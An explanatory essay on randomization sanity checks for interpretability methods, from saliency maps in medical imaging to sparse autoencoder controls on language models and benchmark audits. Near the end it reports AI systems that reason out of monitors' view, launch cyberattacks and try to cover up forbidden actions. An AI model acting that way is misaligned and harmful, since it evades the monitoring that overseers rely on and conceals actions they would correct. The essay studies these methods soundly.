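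In *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, the correlation between maps from before and after randomization fell within three steps for every method, at the same rate as the network's accuracy. Most methods ended near zero, but GBP, SmoothGrad and a gradient map called Saliency fell more slowly and kept some correlation even when the whole network was random. In common software, Saliency means the absolute value of the gradient, which may explain why it kept some correlation while Gradient's signed maps lost theirs in 2018.

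*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* treats the randomization test as the "minimum requirement" for an attribution method. It computed its measures for all 47 test patients and compared the share of each map inside the lesion with the share of the image the lesion covers, the score expected from an uninformative map. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* ran a weight randomization check alongside Grad-CAM, occlusion and other analyses.

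The test is also easy to weaken without noticing. *LAYER*, a study of back pain, replaced its network's weights with random ones and took a significant drop in the average size of the saliency scores as confirmation that the scores depend on what the network learned. But the size of a gradient depends on the scale of the weights. Halving every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without additive constants shrinks all class scores and gradients to an eighth of their size but doesn't change the predicted classes or the ranking of the pixels. The average can therefore fall even when the network has lost nothing it learned.

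Other studies use saliency maps without a test of this kind, or with a different one. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a model to detect tuberculosis in the chest X-rays of immigrants and refugees. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* reports that they made heatmaps with Grad-CAM and XRAI and looked at a small selection. They had no expert markings to compare the maps with and called the step exploratory.

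In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet without knowing which model had produced them. Of these, 37 marked the right slice of the scan, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found little agreement between the maps of glaucoma classifiers and the regions that doctors look at. The agreement it did find on its own images disappeared on images from other sources. Neither result shows whether the saliency method or the network was at fault, which the randomization test was supposed to help determine.

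### Why researchers kept using methods that had failed

These studies show that each practice exists, but not how common it is. Papers that run the randomization test are easy to find because they name it, but papers whose authors had never heard of it give no sign of that. A list of examples is therefore not enough to support the claim that the field was slow to take up the correction.

One explanation is that people like the maps even when the maps don't help them. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation (GBP) highly as an explanation. They also cite an experiment in which saliency maps did not improve clinicians' readings beyond what the network's prediction alone achieved.

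Software makes the methods easy to use but does not always include warnings about them. One exception is a MathWorks project that computes Gradient, GBP and DeconvNet maps and lets a user switch between them by changing one word. It randomizes the last layers of a small classifier and shows that only Gradient's map changes much. MathWorks warns that the other two "might not be useful" for understanding a network's decisions. The example randomizes only two layers with weights, both near the output, so it demonstrates the part of the 2018 result that still held after the erratum. The project had four stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so probably few people have seen the warning.

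Reviews also still describe the old methods. Wang and colleagues explained GBP and DeconvNet in 2024, and the drawback their description mentions is that neither method can show what counts against a class. That is true but less serious than a method ignoring the upper layers. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* also lists GBP and Guided Grad-CAM among the established methods. Reviews have good reason to describe methods that people have used, so this shows only that newcomers will keep encountering them.

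The lack of an agreed replacement seems to me a stronger explanation. In the chest X-ray study, XRAI located abnormalities best but failed the randomization test on both collections, while Grad-CAM passed the test but located abnormalities no better than a fixed blob. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the abnormality instead, but that requires expert markings on thousands of images. The tuberculosis researchers had no such markings, and a heatmap was the only kind of localization they could get without them.

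Distance from the machine-learning literature must be part of the explanation, since Wang and colleagues counted more than 200,000 search results for "explainable AI". But it is not all of it, because researchers who study cattle diseases and heart recordings found the test and used it well.

Some users may have had good reasons to keep using GBP after 2020. They could cite the erratum, the chest X-ray study in which GBP passed, and Yona and Greenfeld's argument that the original test was confounded. None of these shows that GBP can explain why a network chose one class over another, but together they make it unreasonable to assume that everyone who used it later was unaware of the criticism. Similarly, not every use of Grad-CAM is a sign of slow uptake, since it passed in 2018.

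A fair way to measure the correction's effect would be to take a random sample of papers with saliency maps from each year since about 2015 and record each paper's method, what its authors used the map for and whether they ran a control. If the correction worked, GBP's share should have fallen after 2018 relative to Grad-CAM's. Even then, the correction might not be the cause, because networks changed in the same years. Many newer ones, such as EfficientDet, contain no ReLUs, and on those GBP is the same as ordinary Gradient. Researchers may have stopped using GBP because it no longer gave a different result.

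## The same kind of control in language-model interpretability

The 2018 randomization test compares a method's output for a trained network with its output for a random one. The comparison doesn't depend on images, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers made similar comparisons for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for finding interpretable parts of language models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

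A language model cuts text into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number in it rarely has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model uses more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the few concepts present at that moment. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to find those directions:

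$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, whose entries researchers call features, and the function $f$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. In the original design, training minimizes

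$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. Newer designs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

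The formula rewards short, accurate reconstructions and contains nothing about meaning. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers judge SAEs by substitute scores. The last column gives the value that an SAE with no information would get:

| Score | How researchers compute it | Value without information |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces | 0 |
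| Automated interpretability score | One language model describes a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active | 0.5 |
| Sparse probing | A simple classifier recognises a concept, such as a profession, from one or a few features | 0.5 |
| Causal editing (the RAVEL benchmark) | Researchers change features to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that other facts stay the same | About 0.5 |

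The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5.

### Autoencoders for random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used each model in five states:

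| State | What they changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions | The learned token vectors |
| Fully re-randomized | All weights | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Step 0 | They took the model as it was before training | Nothing learned |
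| Noise control | They gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred | The trained weights, without the text |

The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time, and were trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues drew 100 random features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. To test a description, they marked tokens in a passage and asked the model whether those tokens activate the feature. The score was the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one.

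The random models scored about as well as the trained ones, and both were far from the noise control. Explained variance showed broadly the same pattern. On the 160-million-parameter model, the result held for SAEs of four sizes and two levels of sparsity. A high score alone therefore does not show that a model has learned any computation.

A plausible explanation for the similarity is that a transformer with random weights still preserves information about the text. It gives the word "river" a random vector, but the same one every time, and each layer adds its output to that vector without replacing it. The shortcuts in a ResNet preserve information in the same way. A feature that is active on "river" is therefore easy to find, and a language model can describe it accurately. The noise control removes the consistent link between a word and its vector.

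Heap and colleagues also pointed out that a random layer need not destroy superposition. If an activation is $x = Dz$ with a sparse $z$, then multiplying it by a weight matrix gives $Wx = (WD)z$, so the same sparse $z$ describes the result. For example, let the directions in $D$ be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let $z$ = (0, 0, 2), so that only the third direction is active. The activation is (2, 2). A matrix $W$ with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns it into (0, 4), which is 2 times the transformed third direction, (0, 2). In toy experiments, a random two-layer network also seemed to make its inputs sparser, even when they were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues did not settle which of the two effects explains the results on Pythia.

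The trained and random models did differ in which tokens activated their features. For each feature, the group took the passages that activated it most and computed the entropy of its activity over the vocabulary. A feature active only on "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on four words has 2 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference and may even be higher for the simpler features, since "the word river" is easier to use as a description than an abstract theme. In the largest model, the trained version's scores fell in the later layers.

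Another standard measure is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. This measure makes sense only for trained models, because a random model predicts badly with either the original activations or the reconstruction.

The conclusion became narrower between versions. The January 2025 preprint was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its introduction suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The ICLR 2026 version is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and finds the similarity "in many settings". Its conclusion adds that SAEs of trained models may well contain meaningful features, but that average scores are not enough to show this. The Google Brain group had likewise criticized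 all the saliency methods it tested in its workshop paper, then distinguished between them a few months later.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A random language model tests whether a score depends on what the language model learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. They built three controls:

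- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random weights that determine which inputs activate a feature. The decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and may move each of them only as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. The table shows the BatchTopK results with about 160 active features, averaged over three runs:

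| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the controls match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these scores come from different controls, and no single control matched the trained SAE on all three measures. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.554 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing and 0.659 on probing.

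The appendix gives a fuller count of 30 comparisons for each score, covering five control variants, two SAE designs and three model layers. The trained SAE was significantly better than the control in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one feature and in 20 for causal editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the comparisons with no significant difference are weak evidence that the control is equally good. In causal editing, six of these ten ties come from the soft-frozen decoder, which tied in all its comparisons. The trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of the 24 comparisons with controls that had a completely frozen part.

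The soft-frozen decoder is also the least random of the three. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a direction at right angles to it, which training determines. So a feature that began in a random direction can end with a cosine of about 0.6 to a real concept, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of such a decoder containing a direction within 0.8 of a given concept is below $10^{-315}$. That is correct, but it does not rule out the decoder learning a great deal about concepts at a cosine of about 0.6.

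They built this control because, in one run, the SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, against a final 0.86, while most feature directions were still close to their random starting points. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. At 0.95, the learned part can still have a cosine of about 0.3 with a concept.

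The editing results also depend on the test's floor, the score that even a broken SAE gets. On Llama-3-8B, one of the frozen controls explained none of the variance and had probing accuracy exactly at chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. The benchmark hardly separates a working SAE from a broken one on that model, so a control that matches the trained SAE there shows little. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scores far above the floor, and the frozen decoder keeps only a small part of that lead.

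The control results are most troubling for interpretability. The soft-frozen version of BatchTopK averaged 0.88, and GPT-4o-mini described one of its features as time expressions about future events and deadlines. Even with the frozen encoder, roughly 30% of the features scored above 0.7. A random direction in a trained model's activations will sometimes pick out something a reader can name, because the activations already contain meaningful information, and 73,728 directions will include many such cases.

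#### A test with known features

The group also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some directions were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 9% of the directions and JumpReLU 7%, almost all of them among the most common.

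The artificial problem was not too hard for every method. The later version added more designs, and three of the four recovered only 7–9%, while a plain TopK SAE did much better. On the real activations, TopK lost its advantage, and the frozen controls remained competitive with it too. A high explained variance therefore does not show that an SAE has found the right directions, even though trained SAEs beat the controls on that score every time.

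#### Responses

One could reply that features work in groups, so a single feature shouldn't be expected to match a concept. Korznikov and colleagues answered that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time, and that the controls also did well with five features, with gaps of 3.0% to 7.9%. But their tables give the reply some support, because in five of the six settings the best control fell further behind the trained SAE with five features than with one.

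The wording softened here as well. The February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract listed by ICML says instead that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The later text calls the findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

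### Auditing the scores

If a random control matches a trained SAE, the problem may be the score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the scores themselves. Chanin had helped develop SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE scores, so this was another correction from within the field.

Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them 28 times during training. Two of the scores, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, fell as training went on. For the first, researchers train a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the features most associated with gender. For the second, they switch off the features that matter most for recognising one class and measure whether recognition of that class suffers more than recognition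 of related classes. With 500 features switched off, both scores were higher for barely trained SAEs than for finished ones.

Chanin then used artificial activations with known directions and built an oracle SAE containing the true directions and exact feature values. Spurious Correlation Removal ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above this oracle. Targeted Probe Perturbation, at its usual setting, had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the SAEs' true quality. Sparse probing had correlations of up to 0.87, but its scores saturated. Almost every SAE had more than 99% accuracy at detecting the known features, although some had recovered the directions much better than others.

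The audit also helps readers interpret the gaps in the frozen-control study. Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different. For probing with one feature, that threshold was 0.035, slightly larger than the study's headline gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the control. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, however, which makes smaller gaps detectable. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and has a threshold of 0.004. Running the frozen controls on that version would be a better test of whether the gap is real.

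Reconstruction error was the most reproducible measure in Chanin's audit and the best at distinguishing similar SAEs. But the known-features experiment showed that it is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right directions.

#### Stability under paraphrase

Researchers also ask whether a feature stays active when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured this for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older small language model, in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026). As they enlarged the SAE and allowed more active features, the probability that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For common features, it stayed above 0.95.

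To separate the effects of SAE size and the limit on active features, they trained SAEs of three sizes with three limits each. Size hardly mattered. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 active features lowered the survival rate from 0.645 to 0.497, although it improved reconstruction. Rare features often rank just inside the cutoff, where a slight change in wording lets a competitor outrank them. Those nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Adding a training term that keeps the original features ranked above their competitors raised the survival of rare features by 8.83 percentage points.

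This tests stability, and a random direction might pass. Huang and colleagues cite the frozen controls as a reason not to trust reconstruction alone, but their main comparisons are between trained SAEs. A rare feature in their study is active on at most 5% of activations, so a feature that switched on at random would survive a paraphrase at most 5% of the time. A frozen encoder's features would survive far more often, because a sentence and its paraphrase produce similar activations. Their survival rate would be the right baseline for interpreting a result such as 0.650.

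### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If 100 quantities are unrelated to the thing being tested, about five will pass a 5% significance test by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. Its example is a BERT model with random weights, run on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activation patterns correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. The correlations would not be significant after the standard correction. Cases are harder when a result is well above chance but no better than a random network's,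 as with the interpretability scores on Pythia.

The proposed remedy turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. A researcher computes the same statistic for the trained network and for $B$ random ones. If none of the random networks reaches the trained network's value, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$. For example, if a classifier is 85% accurate on a trained network's activations and between 70% and 80% accurate on those of 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The relevant gain is measured from 80%, the random networks' best result, rather than from chance at 50%.

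Besides full randomization, researchers can re-randomize a single block to test where a result comes from, or use a partly trained copy to test when in training it appeared. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such controls as needing little compute because most require no retraining. That holds for a classifier on existing activations, but every SAE control needs a new SAE. Each one took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single data-centre graphics card, so the three frozen controls took about a day and a half. That is manageable for one layer of a small model, but covering every layer of a large one would take a lot of compute.

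### How far the analogy with saliency maps holds

According to the first version of the Pythia paper, a technique meant to explain what a model learned in training should distinguish trained models from untrained ones. This is almost word for word the reasoning of the 2018 saliency paper, which the later version cites. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the saliency result first among its examples, followed by classifiers on activations, SAEs and circuits (small subnetworks that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour).

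Both fields also needed the controls for the same reason: they accepted explanations that looked plausible and had no correct answer to compare them with. Viewers accepted a saliency map because it outlined the bird, and a feature passes when a language model finds that its examples fit a short description. Researchers had already scaled SAEs to large commercial models, including Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, before the random-transformer study appeared. Language researchers had less excuse for the delay than vision researchers, because some of them had compared classifiers on trained and random embeddings as early as 2018. Still, their delay was shorter. Less than a year and a half passed between the first widely cited SAE papers on language models in late 2023 and the control on Pythia, compared with about four years between guided backpropagation and its randomization test.

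*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well, so a method returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. A study that Chanin cites gives this some support. Two SAEs that differed only in their random starting point shared about 30% of their features. Better scores would not solve this problem, because the data would still not single out one set of features.

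The best argument against the analogy is that a random transformer contains real structure. An SAE is supposed to describe activations, and a feature for "river" correctly describes a random model's activations. A guided backpropagation map, by contrast, is supposed to show why the network preferred one class, yet it hardly depends on the layers that decide this. Researchers also train a new SAE for each random model, so the SAE is fitted to the model it describes. The entropy results confirm that the features differ even where the scores agree.

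A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports a similar view from Adam Karvonen, the lead author of SAEBench, and Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher. They considered the Pythia result valid but thought the automated scoring explained part of it. The commenter also expected SAEs to learn features of the data more than features of the model. That concedes much to the critics, since people who use SAEs for safety want to know what the model does with the data. If the structure comes from the text alone, they learn little about the model from a list of the text's regularities.

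Defenders of SAEs can also point to interventions. A researcher can change an SAE feature inside the running model and watch what the model writes, whereas a saliency map is only a picture. The frozen controls support this advantage to some extent, because the completely frozen ones mostly did worse than the trained SAEs on the editing test. But interventions need controls too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which causal methods produced explanations for random networks, and the broken SAE's score of 0.485 shows that an intervention benchmark can have a misleadingly high floor.

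Researchers also disagree about whether steering with SAE features works better than simpler methods. Chanin cites AxBench, a comparison in which prompting the model did better than SAEs. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone*, a rhymed account of the dispute between supporters of SAEs and supporters of causal methods, mentions a reply whose title states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

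The results so far are stronger evidence against inferring a real feature from a high score than against SAEs themselves. For guided backpropagation, researchers had both a failed test and a proof that explained the failure from the formula. Nobody has such a proof for SAEs. The nearest equivalent is the known result that learning a dictionary of sparse directions can have several solutions, which explains why an SAE might find the wrong directions but does not show that it usually does. But the scores were the main evidence that SAEs worked, so without them the method has less support than its users believed.

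### Practice by the end of 2026

Some new papers include controls of this kind. Chanin's experiments with artificial activations included three deliberately damaged SAEs alongside the perfect one. Korznikov and colleagues published their code and a checklist for evaluating a new SAE. They recommend training the three frozen controls with the same data and settings as the new SAE, comparing them on every score used to argue for it, repeating the runs with several seeds, and reading each gap separately without a single pass or fail. Saliency researchers were slow to learn that last point. Huang and colleagues' paper on SAE reliability is careful but does not have a random control at its centre. These examples do not show how common either practice is.

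The largest laboratories changed course mainly for reasons other than random baselines. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs in March 2025 and announced in the title that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. According to Chanin, the key finding came from a safety-relevant classification task and agreed with other work in which ordinary supervised methods beat SAEs. A supervised method is a stricter baseline than a random one because it shows what a user could have used instead. DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 the same year, as the successor to its open collection of SAEs.

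In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving specific problems on the way to safe advanced AI, and now wanted to measure progress by empirical feedback. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited as influential Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being evaluated. Testing on practical tasks avoids some of the problems with proxy metrics, but controls are still needed because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, a random network can also score impressively on a benchmark of usefulness.

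Anthropic announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is the need to investigate actual incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

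Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such translation tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Because these tools produce fluent text that readers are likely to find plausible, they need controls at least as much as SAEs do.

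Anthropic still uses SAEs. The June edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new variant that averages over turns of a conversation. An item in the May edition discusses how to predict which features will steer a model's behaviour, which implies that some features do not.

LRP, a method from the saliency period, has also returned. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved Jacobian lens that uses it for the backward pass. The lens reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers by averaging derivatives over many positions in a text. Some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, so the new version also discards groups of positions that produce poor readings. The developers found that it brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Only some LRP rules lose the signal from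 a network's upper layers, and randomizing just those layers of the language model would show whether the rule used here is one of them.
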